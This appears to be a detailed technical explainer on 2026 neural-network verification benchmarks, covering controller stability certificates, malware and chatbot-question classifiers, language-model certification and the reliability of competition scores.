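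A safety certificate supports a weaker claim, that the machine stays safe even if it never settles. It is a function B that marks every state with B(x) ≤ 0 as safe, and it also has to meet two conditions:

- Constraint satisfaction: if B(x) ≤ 0, then x obeys the safety constraint.
- Forward invariance: if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x⁺) ≤ 0.

A machine that starts in the marked set can then never leave it or break the constraint. Suppose the constraint in the example is |x| ≤ 1 and B(x) = |x| − 0.8. Every marked state has |x| ≤ 0.8, which obeys the constraint, and the next state has |x⁺| ≤ 0.56, so it is also marked. The same certificate would work for a controller that gave x⁺ = −x. A deviation that started at 0.5 would then alternate between 0.5 and −0.5 forever, without settling or becoming unsafe.

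### A drone with learned dynamics

LSNC-ReLU comes from the α,β-CROWN team. It concerns a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, simplified to move only in a vertical plane. Six numbers describe its state: two position coordinates, its tilt, and the rate of change of each. The team trained both the controller and the Lyapunov function.

The earlier lsnc benchmark used general nonlinear dynamics. LSNC-ReLU instead uses a shallow ReLU network trained to imitate the quadrotor's motion, so the tools do not have to handle sines or cosines. Ladner and colleagues list 275 parameters for the benchmark, compared with about 13,000 for one ACAS Xu network.

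Each of the 80 instances covers a randomly chosen ring, the set of states with V(x) between two numbers c₁ and c₂. The average time limit is about 27 seconds.

| Tool | Proved | Violated | Decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 68 | 12 | 80 (100%) |
| Vibecheck | 68 | 12 | 80 (100%) |
| NNV | 0 | 9 | 9 (11.2%) |
| PyRAT | 0 | 8 | 8 (10.0%) |

No other tool decided any instance. Five tools, including CORA and nnenum, did not enter, but the teams behind NeuralSAT, N2V and SuperSimple did.

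The small network is hard to verify because the property covers a wide range of states. In the one-dimensional example, the next state is 0.4x for x between 0.1 and 1. A tool that bounds the two copies of V separately gets an upper bound of 0.4 for V(x⁺) and a lower bound of 0.1 for V(x). Its upper bound on D is then 0.3, although the true maximum is −0.06.

Splitting the range at 0.24 and 0.58 solves the problem, because the bound is below 0 in each of the three pieces. On the negative side, where V falls more slowly, the tool needs seven pieces. Seven pieces along each of six dimensions would make 117,649 boxes. Linear bounds reduce the number of boxes, but it still grows quickly with dimension.

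Each of the 12 violations is a state in the ring from which the model breaks the stability condition. This does not show that the drone would crash, because V may rise for one step and fall again later, or a different Lyapunov function may work for the same controller. The violations do rule out this V as a proof of stability for any sublevel set that contains one of those states. The 68 proofs do not necessarily amount to a proof for the whole region, because randomly chosen rings can overlap or leave gaps.

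### Clipping the boxes

α,β-CROWN gained a new way of handling such problems in 2025. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, describe how a tool can reuse a failed proof to shrink the region that it still has to check.

Suppose the property is F(x) ≥ 0 for two inputs between 0 and 1, and the tool has computed this linear bound:

F(x) ≥ 2x₁ + x₂ − 0.8

The bound is −0.8 when both inputs are 0, so the proof fails for the box as a whole. Ordinary branch-and-bound would now split the box, but the bound already proves the property wherever 2x₁ + x₂ is at least 0.8. Any counterexample must therefore have x₁ below 0.4 and x₂ below 0.8. The tool can use what Zhou and colleagues call relaxed clipping to shrink the box to those ranges, which removes 68% of its area with very little computation.

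The shrunken box still includes some points that the tool has already dealt with, because the edge of the corner is slanted. Complete clipping uses the slanted edge when it computes the range of each neuron. For example, if a hidden neuron receives x₁ + x₂ − 1, its input can reach 1 in the original box and 0.2 in the shrunken one, so the neuron could be active in either. In the corner itself, the input is at most −0.2, so the neuron is always inactive and the tool can treat it exactly.

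The tool can find that limit without a general-purpose solver. In the corner, 2x₁ + x₂ − 0.8 is never positive, so subtracting any multiple β ≥ 0 of it cannot lower the result:

x₁ + x₂ − 1 ≤ (1 − 2β)x₁ + (1 − β)x₂ − 1 + 0.8β

Over the original box, the maximum of the right-hand side is 1 for β = 0, −0.1 for β = 0.5 and −0.2 for β = 1, and it rises again for larger β. The best β is always either 0 or a value that makes one of the coefficients 0, so the tool only has to try a few values. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. Zhou and colleagues measured 0.0028 seconds per round on a GPU, compared with 2.47 seconds for the solver Gurobi, even when it was limited to ten iterations.

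They tested both kinds of clipping on the earlier lsnc benchmark, where every version proved the same 40 instances:

| Method | Subproblems | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN without clipping | 142.3 million | 115 s |
| Relaxed clipping | 92.4 million | 99 s |
| Relaxed clipping after each split | 66.4 million | 98 s |
| Complete clipping | 5.3 million | 84 s |

Complete clipping reduced the number of subproblems by 96%, but each one took much longer. Compared with relaxed clipping after each split, it examined 92% fewer subproblems but took only 14% less time. But it was slower than relaxed clipping on ACAS Xu, and on NN4Sys it took 2,846 seconds, versus 1,581 without clipping.

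The gap between the tools in 2026 therefore seems to depend more on the ability to process millions of small boxes within seconds than on clipping. α,β-CROWN had already proved all 40 lsnc instances without clipping, by processing more than a million subproblems per second. It processed about 3.6 million per instance, compared with about 52,000 for ACAS Xu. Vibecheck also runs branch-and-bound on a GPU, and its developers do not mention clipping. However, nobody has published a test on LSNC-ReLU that separates the effect of clipping from that of speed.

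Clipping makes a bigger difference on larger problems. Zhou and colleagues also tried to prove stability for a 2D quadrotor across a large region of states, with a limit of three days. α,β-CROWN did not finish without clipping. It took 58 hours with relaxed clipping, and 22 hours and 1.1 billion subproblems with complete clipping. When they enlarged the region, it finished only with complete clipping, in 29 hours. A manufacturer could easily run a day of computation for such a proof, but the competition's 27-second instances are a poor guide to how much computation it needs.

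### Certificates for standard control tasks

Researchers at Tsinghua University and Carnegie Mellon University proposed the cersyve benchmark, which tests safety certificates. Each network combines a certificate with the controller, the dynamics and the safety constraint. The networks have between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters, and the tasks have two to six state variables. The input region is the whole bounded state space, so a proof covers every state within the stated limits.

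The proposers provide two versions of each certificate, one after initial training and one after further adjustment. The 2026 set has 12 instances, with an average limit of about a minute and a half:

| Tool | Proved | Violated | Decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, Vibecheck | 6 | 6 | 12 (100%) |
| PyRAT, CORA | 5 | 6 | 11 (91.7%) |
| ACT | 3 | 6 | 9 (75.0%) |
| N2V, SobolBox, SuperSimple | 0 | 6 | 6 (50.0%) |
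| NNV | 1 | 4 | 5 (41.7%) |
| nnenum | 0 | 3 | 3 (25.0%) |

The even split suggests that, for each of six tasks, the initial certificate failed and the adjusted one passed. If so, the benchmark is another example of alternating between training and verification, as the NN4Sys team did for its database index. The proposers' full software includes training methods that work this way.

SuperSimple found all six violations but completed none of the proofs, so the false certificates were easy to refute, while proving the true ones required splitting. Three tools from separate teams gave the same answer on every instance, so these proofs are better supported than those for LSNC-ReLU, where only two tools completed any proofs. But 12 instances are too few to show how reliably the tools would handle other control tasks.

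A proved certificate can also be of little use. If B is positive everywhere, no state is marked safe and both conditions hold automatically. If only a tiny region is marked, the proof is correct but the machine spends most of its time outside that region. Engineers therefore have to measure the size of the marked region as well as prove the two conditions.

### Cruise control and a disputed answer

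Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set speed but slows it down when the car ahead gets too close. The benchmark is new in 2026 and has one network and 50 properties, with an average time limit of about 100 seconds. It is available only in VNN-LIB 2.0 and, according to its full name, is nonlinear. Ladner and colleagues publish no description of the properties, so readers can see how well the tools performed but can't tell which guarantees a driver would gain.

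| Tool | Proved | Violated | Decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 34 | 16 | 50 (100%) |
| Vibecheck | 32 | 17 | 49 (98.0%) |
| PyRAT | 32 | 17 | 49 (98.0%) |
| N2V | 23 | 16 | 39 (78.0%) |
| NNV | 18 | 1 | 19 (38.0%) |

α,β-CROWN answered every instance and reported 16 violations, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17. α,β-CROWN must therefore have claimed to prove at least one property that Vibecheck reported as violated, and at least one that PyRAT reported as violated.

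None of the three tools lost points. α,β-CROWN would have lost 150 points if the disputed counterexample had been exact, so the counterexample must have been valid only within the competition's tolerance of 0.0001 on the network's output. The property may hold by a tiny margin or fail by an amount too small to distinguish from rounding error.

An engineer does not need to know which answer is correct. If the output were a distance in metres, the disputed margin would be about a tenth of a millimetre, far less than the error of any sensor on a car. It is safer to set a slightly stricter limit and treat the original property as unresolved.

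### Following the machine through time

In ARCH-COMP's category for closed-loop systems, tools verify a neural controller together with the machine it controls. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of four tools on the same 12 benchmarks as the year before.

The tools use reachability analysis. They start with a set of possible states and compute a set that is certain to contain every state the system could reach after one control step. They then repeat the calculation from that new set. If none of the computed sets includes a dangerous state, the machine is safe for the period simulated, but the proof does not cover any later time. This method needs no Lyapunov function or certificate.

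ARCH-COMP has its own cruise control benchmark, with a published definition that may differ from the one in VNN-COMP. Two cars travel at 30 to 32 metres per second, at least 79 metres apart, when the lead car suddenly slows down. A network with five layers of 20 neurons sets the following car's acceleration every 0.1 seconds. For the next five seconds, the gap must satisfy:

gap ≥ 10 + 1.4 × speed of the following car

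At 30 metres per second, the required gap is 52 metres. All four tools proved the property, in between 0.1 and 3.2 seconds, but the other benchmarks varied greatly in difficulty. The table gives the time in seconds for some of them, with a dash where a tool gave no proof:

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Quadrotor, 12 state variables | 33 | 3,466 | – | – |
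| Robot navigation, standard training | 412 | 135 | – | – |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 2.3 | 22 | 33 | 7.6 |
| Pole balanced on a cart | – | – | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking | – | – | – | – |

The two benchmarks without a full proof have small controllers. CORA verified the balanced pole only after shrinking each starting range to 40% of its width, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume. JuliaReach verified spacecraft docking only after halving the range of starting velocities.

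The difficulty comes mainly from repetition, because each computed set is slightly too large and the next step starts from that error. Cruise control requires 50 control steps and the balanced pole 500. In the docking problem, simulated paths looked stable while CORA's computed set grew uncontrollably. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty there to the nonlinear safety limit, which ties the permitted speed to the distance from the other spacecraft.

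A Lyapunov function avoids this build-up because the tool checks only one step, and the result holds for unlimited time. But someone has to find a suitable function first, and proving that it works can take a day, as with the larger quadrotor problems.

How a controller is trained also affects how hard it is to verify. For the robot navigation task, researchers trained one controller in the standard way and another on whole sets of possible states. CORA verified the second about 180 times faster, and two of the four tools could verify only the second.

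ARCH-COMP also covers the feedback loop that the ACAS Xu properties leave out. Its VerticalCAS benchmark uses nine networks to give vertical advice, one for each previous advisory. The two aircraft must differ in altitude by more than 100 feet in each of the first ten seconds. Under the worst permitted pilot response, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved this for one of four starting descent rates and found violations for the other three. A violation is a warning sign but not necessarily a near collision, because the aircraft are then still at least 15 seconds from meeting horizontally.

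### When the model is wrong

Every proof about a controller depends on a model of the machine, and small modelling choices can change the result. In an ARCH-COMP pendulum benchmark, three tools proved that the controller brings the pendulum into a safe range within half a second if it updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The immrax team assumed continuous updates instead and found a starting state from which the pendulum enters the range too late.

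The one-dimensional example shows how inaccurate the model can be before the proven result fails in the real system. The model assumes that a deviation grows by 20% per step without control. If the real figure is 40%, a negative deviation still shrinks, to 0.9x. If it is 60%, the next state is 1.1x and the deviation grows without limit, even though the proof was correct for the model.

A fixed error has a milder effect. Suppose the real next state differs from the model's prediction by at most δ, and V changes by at most L for each unit of change in the state. The real machine still moves towards the target wherever this condition holds:

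V(x) − V(x⁺) > L·δ

In the example, L is 1, and V falls by at least 0.3|x| in the model. If δ is 0.06, the real deviation is guaranteed to shrink only while it exceeds 0.2. The machine then settles into a band around the target instead of reaching it exactly. The safety certificate holds for errors of up to 0.24, because the model's next state is at least that far inside the marked set.

For LSNC-ReLU, nobody has published such a value of δ. The 68 proofs therefore apply only to the network that approximates the quadrotor, and a real drone could behave differently in the same state. The cersyve networks may have the same limitation, since some of their tasks have nonlinear dynamics but Ladner and colleagues list only ReLU networks.

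An engineer could close part of this gap with another proof. A verifier that handles sines and cosines could bound the difference between the learned dynamics and the quadrotor's equations across the whole region. The engineer would then require V to fall by more than that difference at every step, which is stricter than plain decrease and may be harder to prove. Wind, a heavier load or a worn motor can still make the drone deviate from the equations, and only flight measurements can show by how much.

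## Malware, text and speech classifiers

MalBeWare sorts malware, and safeNLP recognizes certain questions to a chatbot. Their inputs, program files and sentences, consist of separate symbols, so most points in a region around one input do not correspond to any file or sentence. By contrast, a drone's tilt or a car's speed can take any value within a range, so most points in a controller's input region are states the machine could be in. A third benchmark, Smart Turn, uses sound and video to judge whether a speaker has finished.

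### Malware as pictures

A program file is a sequence of bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255, so it can be turned into a greyscale image with one pixel per byte. Related malware often shares code and produces similar patterns in these images, so an ordinary image classifier can learn to tell malware families apart.

MalBeWare very probably comes from *Case Study* (2024) by Robinette, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, though Ladner and colleagues do not describe the benchmark. Robinette and colleagues shrank each malware picture to 64 by 64 pixels and trained three networks to sort the pictures into 25 malware families. The simplest network connects the 4,096 pixels directly to 25 outputs, which takes 4,096 × 25 + 25 = 102,425 parameters, close to the 102,000 in the benchmark's smallest network. The study's property requires the network to name the same family when each pixel shifts by up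 to 1, 2 or 3 steps on the 255-step scale.

The competition checks 50 properties on each of three networks, with an average time limit of about 100 seconds. α,β-CROWN decided all 150 instances, proving 121 and finding violations in 29. SuperSimple, which never splits a problem, decided 149. NeuralSAT and Bright, a verifier from the University of Kent, also decided 149, and Vibecheck decided 148.

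Some tools were slow at this in 2024. NNV averaged 710 seconds per image on a laptop for the largest network and the widest pixel range. In 2026, on a stronger machine, NNV decided 136 of the 150 instances within the much shorter time limit.

### What a pixel change means for a program

Changing a byte slightly can alter what a program does, whereas a slightly changed photograph still shows the same thing. On Intel-type processors, for example, 116 can be the code for "jump if equal" and 117 the code for "jump if not equal". Changing that byte from 116 to 117, one step on the grey scale, reverses a decision in the program. Many other changes would stop the program from running.

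Shrinking the picture complicates this further. Suppose a file has 409,600 bytes and fills a picture of 640 by 640 pixels. If the shrinking step averages neighbouring pixels, each pixel in the small picture is the mean of 100 bytes. An attacker who replaced one of those bytes could move the mean by at most 2.55 steps, so a proof for 3 steps would cover that edit. It would also cover one such edit in every group of 100 bytes, or 4,096 edits in total.

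Real attackers have easier options that the property doesn't cover. They can often append data to the end of a program without affecting how it runs. If they add 64 rows to this picture, each small pixel covers 11 rows instead of 10, and the original program fills only the top 58 of the small picture's 64 rows. This moves most of the patterns and is likely to change many pixels by far more than 3 steps. Malware authors also commonly compress or encrypt a program to hide their code, which changes nearly every byte.

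The malware classifier's 25 outputs are all malware families, with none for harmless software. A proof therefore shows that the network keeps a sample in its family, but not that it would stop malware from passing as harmless. A violation may only mean that the network confuses two families, both of which an antivirus program would block.

An average over all samples also hides large differences between families. With shifts of up to 2 steps, NNV verified all five test images on all three networks for 14 of the 25 families, but it verified none for Autorun.K or Swizzor.gen!I.

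Robinette and colleagues argue that verification should use changes that make sense for a file. They tested two sets of changes on a second dataset, which separates malware from harmless software using 2,381 measured features, such as file size and the number of imported libraries. When every feature could vary by 0.1% of its range, the tools proved the simplest network robust on 19 of 100 files. This test included changes that no file could have, such as a small fraction of a debug section. When only counts and continuous measurements could vary, the tools proved the network robust on 96 files.

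A feature-based property could also come closer to what an attacker can actually do. The detector in *A Malware Detection Model as a Benchmark for Neural Network Verification* appears to use yes-or-no features that record which short sequences occur in a file. Appending data to a file can add sequences but doesn't remove any, so an engineer could require that switching features from "no" to "yes" never makes the detector classify malware as harmless.

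### From a question to 30 numbers

SafeNLP covers two kinds of question that a chatbot should recognize reliably. One classifier has to recognize questions such as "Are you a robot?" because EU law requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human. The other recognizes medical questions, which a developer may want a chatbot to avoid answering.

*NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) describes the method and the data. The first dataset has 6,800 entries, of which 2,720 are questions about the chatbot's identity and 680 are ambiguous. The researchers count the ambiguous ones as identity questions as a precaution. The second dataset has 1,417 medical questions and 1,500 non-medical ones.

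The language model Sentence-BERT turns each sentence into a list of numbers, known as an embedding. Sentences with similar meanings should get similar embeddings. The benchmark uses 30 numbers per sentence, which go into a classifier with one hidden layer of 128 neurons and two outputs. The tools verify only the classifier, which has just 4,226 parameters.

### A box around paraphrases

For each identity or medical question, the proposers generate variations by changing characters and words and by rephrasing it with another language model, Vicuna. They then compute all the embeddings and take the smallest box that contains them.

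With two numbers instead of 30, the embeddings might be:

| Sentence | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Are you a robot? | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Are you a robto? | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Am I chatting with a machine? | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Is there a human on the other end? | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The box runs from 0.2 to 0.6 in the first coordinate and from 0.5 to 0.9 in the second. The tool has to prove that the classifier labels every point in the box as an identity question.

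Suppose the classifier does so whenever the second number minus the first is above 0. The four sentences give 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3, so it classifies all of them correctly. But the corner at (0.6, 0.5) gives −0.1, which violates the property. No sentence in the list is close to that corner, which is in the box only because the box's sides must be parallel to the axes.

A tilted box fits better. A box in which the sum of the two numbers lies between 0.7 and 1.5 and their difference between 0.2 and 0.3 still contains all four sentences but has a quarter of the area, and the property holds everywhere in it. Casadio and colleagues propose rotating boxes in this way. A box in 30 dimensions has more than a billion corners, nearly all far from any of the sentences used to build it. The ideal shape would be the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all the points, but finding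 it in many dimensions takes too much computation.

In 2026 two tools decided all 1,080 instances within the 20-second limit for each instance. The table leaves out the lowest-scoring tools, as well as NeuralSAT and nnenum, which gave many wrong answers here.

| Tool | Proved | Violated | Decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck | 418 | 662 | 1,080 (100%) |
| PyRAT | 387 | 660 | 1,047 (96.9%) |
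| Bright | 278 | 659 | 937 (86.8%) |
| NNV | 254 | 645 | 899 (83.2%) |
| CORA | 258 | 639 | 897 (83.1%) |
| SuperSimple | 161 | 662 | 823 (76.2%) |

The classifiers fail on 61% of the boxes, even though the proposers trained them against attacks that search such regions. The proposers chose the boxes at random from the full set, so the rate does not come from selecting hard problems.

A counterexample is a list of 30 numbers, and there is no general way to turn it back into a sentence, so the 61% figure does not mean that the classifiers misread 61% of the questions. Afzal, Gupta and Akshay (2025) similarly point out that an input to an image classifier can break the specification without being a counterexample that an expert in the field would accept as genuine. To show that a chatbot has a real fault, a developer would need to find a sentence whose embedding the classifier gets wrong.

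### The gap between embeddings and sentences

Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch the embedding gap. It also weakens the 418 proofs. If E is the language model that computes the embedding and f is the classifier, the chatbot relies on f(E(s)) for a sentence s. The tools prove only this:

for all v in the box: f(v) = "identity question"

The proof does not cover where E puts a new sentence. A user may phrase the question in a way that nobody generated, and the embedding of that phrasing may lie outside every proved box. If the developer replaces Sentence-BERT with a newer version, the old boxes no longer correspond to the same sentences, and someone has to build and check new ones.

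A box can also wrongly include a sentence. In an example from Casadio and colleagues, a user says they like chatting to humans and asks whether the chatbot is human. Vicuna rephrased this as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks about the chatbot's identity. If the box contains the paraphrase's embedding, a successful proof guarantees the wrong answer for it. Casadio and colleagues use human reviewers and automatic similarity scores to find bad paraphrases, and they measure how often sentences of the wrong class end up in a verified region.

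Making the regions smaller does not solve the problem. Casadio and colleagues first tried small cubes around single embeddings. As they shrank the cubes, a tool could verify more of them, but the cubes contained fewer unseen sentences. Regions built from paraphrases did better on both measures, partly because of their size and partly because of their shape. Training on attacks within those regions also worked better than standard robust training or adding more examples.

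The share of unseen sentences that fall inside proved regions is as important as the number of proofs. A chatbot could test whether a new question lies in a proved region, but by then it could run the classifier instead. The proofs are useful before deployment, and only to the extent that the regions cover what users will ask.

The benchmark also has boxes only around the questions the classifier should catch, so a classifier that labelled every sentence an identity question would satisfy all the disclosure properties. The chatbot would then say it is a machine even when nobody had asked. Preventing that requires separate tests or boxes around ordinary sentences. Even a perfect classifier is only a filter, because a different model writes the chatbot's reply.

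### Has the speaker finished?

When a user pauses, a voice assistant has to decide whether they have finished speaking or are only thinking. Daily's *Smart Turn v2* describes an open-source network that predicts this from audio, so that the assistant does not talk over the user.

The competition's new benchmark shares its name with *Smart Turn Multimodal*, an extension that adds video because mouth movements and gaze can help interpret a pause. The network processes the last eight seconds of sound and the last 32 video frames (about one second) separately, then combines the results into a prediction. It has about 20 million parameters, compared with 8 million for the sound-only *Smart Turn v3.x*.

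Ladner and colleagues list one network and 50 properties, with an average time limit of about 100 seconds, but do not define the properties. The benchmark is available only in the VNN-LIB 2.0 format, probably because the network has two separate inputs. A natural property would be that slight noise in the sound or picture never changes the prediction.

α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck found violations in all 50 instances, and no other tool decided any. As with the monotonic ACAS Xu set, these results do not show whether any tool could prove such a property. Without the permitted amount of noise, it's also impossible to tell whether an ordinary microphone or camera could cause such an error.

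A wrong prediction would usually cause an interruption or an awkward silence. The network classifies one pause at a time, so a proof would not cover a whole conversation. It also would not show whether the assistant understood the words.

### Verifying the language model itself

SafeNLP excludes the language model from the proof because such models are much larger than its classifier and contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. Other researchers have tried to verify language models directly, but their guarantees are weaker than those of exact verification.

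In their survey of earlier work on text, Casadio and colleagues list methods that give definite but incomplete proofs for networks of roughly 100,000 to a million parameters. Larger models, up to about a billion parameters, required randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to a model's input many times and draws a statistical conclusion about the combined answer. The guarantee applies to the smoothed model and has a small chance of being wrong.

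Several recent studies use zonotopes, the shapes that PyRAT and CORA also use. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) applies them to fairness certificates. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses CORA to verify language models and notes that leading verifiers usually give up completeness to handle large networks. Ladner and colleagues also cite ZonoGPT, a 2026 project by the NeuralSAT team that aims to verify large GPT models.

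*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports results for GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. To generate text, GPT-2 scores each of 50,257 tokens (words or parts of words) and uses the scores to choose the next one. The check is whether the highest-scoring token stays the same when the numbers representing the input change slightly.

The method estimates how the scores respond to each input number. Doing this for all 50,257 tokens would take too much computation, so it uses a smaller group of them. It also tracks which changes affect several scores at once, which tightens the bounds on the differences between those scores.

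With a safety factor of 2, which widens the estimated error, the method certified 40% of 50 samples for changes of up to 0.002. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54%, but some certificates were wrong. With a factor of 2, 450 checks on GPT-2 and BERT-tiny, a text classifier with 4.4 million parameters, found no wrong certificates. This is good experimental evidence, but it does not prove that the bounds are always correct.

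| Network | Parameters | Type of guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| SafeNLP classifier | 4,226 | Exact |
| Text networks in earlier work | about 100,000 to 1 million | Definite but incomplete |
| BERT-tiny | 4.4 million | Depends on a tested safety factor |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | Depends on a tested safety factor |
| Models with randomized smoothing | up to about 1 billion | Statistical |

The embedding gap remains even when the check includes the language model. Replacing one word with another usually changes the embedding values by much more than 0.002, so the certified region probably contains no other sentence. The GPT-2 check also covers only the next token, while a chatbot's reply might have 50 tokens, each of which becomes part of the input for the next. To guarantee that the reply identifies the chatbot as a machine, a developer would have to define every acceptable reply and prove that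 the model always produces one of them.

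## How far the scores can be trusted

A solve rate depends on which instances the proposers picked, how much time they allowed and how well each team prepared its tool. For proofs, it also depends on whether the tool is correct. Anyone can check a reported violation by running the network on the counterexample, but when a tool reports a proof in the competition, it gives only a one-word answer, with no evidence to check. α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 63% of the regular-track instances it decided in 2026.

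### Who picks the instances

Proposers can change a solve rate a great deal without touching the networks. Konstantin Kaulen built Challenging Certified Training from six image classifiers. He first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and it ran out of time on only 5% of the 60,000 problems. For each classifier he then picked four problems that had taken less than 100 seconds, three that had taken between 100 and 1,000, and three that had not finished. In the competition, with an average limit of 360 seconds, α,β-CROWN decided 63% of these instances. The same tool on the same networks therefore scores about 95% or 63%, depending on the sample. (The higher figure probably includes images that the classifiers get wrong before any change, which are trivial to refute.)

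The α,β-CROWN team filtered its CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks by removing images that plain CROWN could verify. It kept some images with known counterexamples, about 18% of the CIFAR-100 set, to help expose false proofs. SuperSimple, whose proof method consists of CROWN and a tightened version of it, proved none of the 400 instances in the two benchmarks. It would have proved some on an unfiltered set of images.

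Time limits matter most when the hardest instances take almost the full limit to solve. VGGNet16, a benchmark on a very large image classifier, has 18 instances with an average limit of 1,200 seconds. α,β-CROWN proved 15 of them in under 27 seconds each, but the other three took between 1,051 and 1,103 seconds each. A limit of 1,000 seconds would have cut α,β-CROWN's solve rate from 100% to 83%.

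Ladner and colleagues do not explain why LinearizeNN (15.0 hours) and ml4acopf (11.5 hours) exceed the six-hour cap. The extra time may have made little difference to the best results. Under the cap, the average time limit for ml4acopf would have been 313 seconds, and α,β-CROWN's slowest proof took 308 seconds.

Many of the people involved have more than one role. Six of the 2026 report's nine authors also entered a tool, and tool teams propose benchmarks and vote on them. The main safeguard is that the organisers run every tool on the same instances. They also publish the result files and scoring scripts, and in 2026 they released the evaluation platform, so other researchers can repeat the runs.

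The results show little sign that α,β-CROWN benefited from the seven benchmarks its team proposed. It had or shared the top score on 21 of the 24 regular benchmarks, and its own team proposed the three exceptions (ViT, TinyImageNet and SoundnessBench). Similarly, the CORA team designed a benchmark with short time limits to encourage fast verification, and CORA came eighth on it. The selection of benchmarks seems to affect solve rates much more than the order of the leading tools. Solve rates matter more than that order to an engineer who wants to know whether verification will work on a new network.

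### Settings chosen for each benchmark

Verifiers have many settings, such as how to choose the next split and how long to spend on attacks before attempting a proof. In 2025, according to Kaulen and colleagues, participants chose these settings before the final test sets became public, but the participants already knew the benchmarks. The NNV team adapts its method to each benchmark. The α,β-CROWN team maintains a separate competition version and asks people to use the main version for any other purpose. An engineer who follows that advice gets a tool that nobody has configured for the network they want to verify.

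Good settings can save a lot of time. König, van Rijn and Hoos automated the choice of solver settings for MIPVerify and Venus, two older verifiers based on mixed integer linear programming. This cut their computing time by average factors of up to 4.7 and 10.3 respectively. The figures may not carry over to α,β-CROWN, which works differently. In 2026, Kaulen and Hoos published a method for configuring α,β-CROWN automatically. Kaulen cites the difficulty of configuring such tools as one reason for writing SuperSimple.

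How much a slowdown lowers a tool's solve rate depends on how close its runs come to the time limit. PyRAT's median time on ACAS Xu was 1.18 seconds under a limit of 116 seconds, so it would still decide most instances if it ran ten times more slowly. On VGGNet16, a slowdown of 20% would probably make α,β-CROWN time out on its three hardest proofs.

NeuralSAT, which runs without tuning, decided 78% of the regular-track instances, compared with 94% for α,β-CROWN. The gap reflects differences in method as well as tuning.

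SuperSimple offers a lower baseline. Kaulen wrote it partly to show what someone without specialist knowledge or powerful hardware can expect, and it ran on a machine without a graphics processor. Its overall solve rate of 46% is flattering, because more than half of the instances it decided come from safeNLP. Without safeNLP, SuperSimple decided 32% and α,β-CROWN 91%. The rates vary widely between benchmarks:

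| Benchmark | SuperSimple | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| MalBeWare | 99.3% | 100% |
| Distribution shift | 84.7% | 100% |
| CORA | 81.7% | 84.4% |
| safeNLP | 76.2% | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 49.5% | 100% |
| LinearizeNN | 25.0% | 100% |
| ml4acopf | 24.6% | 98.6% |
| NN4Sys | 13.4% | 100% |
| YOLO | 11.1% | 91.7% |
| Collins RUL CNN | 0% | 100% |

Kaulen suggests that a benchmark is largely solved if a method as simple as SuperSimple decides almost every instance. MalBeWare clearly meets that standard. SuperSimple scored zero on the Collins aircraft-maintenance benchmark, which other tools solved easily, probably for a technical reason such as an operation it could not read.

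### What the penalties count

The organisers imposed 1,135 penalties in the regular track:

| Tool | Penalties | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | Most of those it entered |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP (54), MalBeWare (2), ACAS Xu (1), cersyve (1) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | Distribution shift (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN |
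| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, N2V and Bright received none.

The table does not show how many of these were false proofs, because Ladner and colleagues count false proofs together with missing or invalid counterexamples. An engineer needs to know the difference because a false proof can lead to an unsafe network going into use, while a faulty counterexample wastes someone's time. Agate's developer attributes many of its penalties to a last-minute bug in the code that writes counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues do not explain the 86 penalties for NeuralSAT or the 54 for nnenum on safeNLP.

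A small rounding error can invalidate a counterexample. Suppose a property allows an input of at most 0.1, and a tool finds a violation exactly at that limit. The nearest number to 0.1 in 32-bit format is about 0.1000000015. If the tool writes that number to its file, the input lies just outside the permitted range, and the organisers allow no tolerance on inputs.

False proofs are hard to catch. Nobody knows the right answer to most instances in advance, so the organisers accept a proof unless another tool supplies an exact counterexample. If every other tool misses the violation, the false proof earns full points.

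The penalty discourages guessing only where violations are common enough. If a tool reports "proved" without a proof, and p is the probability that another tool supplies a counterexample, the expected number of points is:

10·(1 − p) − 150·p = 10 − 160·p

This is positive when p is below 1/16, or about 6%. On a benchmark whose proposers have removed every image with a known counterexample, p can easily be that low.

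### SobolBox and ACT

SobolBox, by Sarthak Das of the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, tests a network by running it, without analyzing its internals. It tries points spread evenly over the permitted inputs, then uses optimization to search for higher and lower outputs near the most promising points. If the range of outputs it finds contains no violation, it can report "proved". The true range may be wider, and Das calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound".

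A narrow spike shows how such an answer can be wrong. Take a small ReLU network with one input between 0 and 1:

y = max(0, 1 − 10,000·|x − 0.3|)

Suppose a property requires the output y to stay below 0.5, and y is 0 almost everywhere but rises to 1 at x = 0.3. A sampling tool that tests a thousand evenly spaced points (0.0005, 0.0015 and so on) would get 0 at each one and find no violation. An optimizer starting from those points would have no slope to follow, because the output is flat around them. A sound verifier could never prove the property, because its upper bound on y is at least 1 for any part of the input range that contains 0.3.

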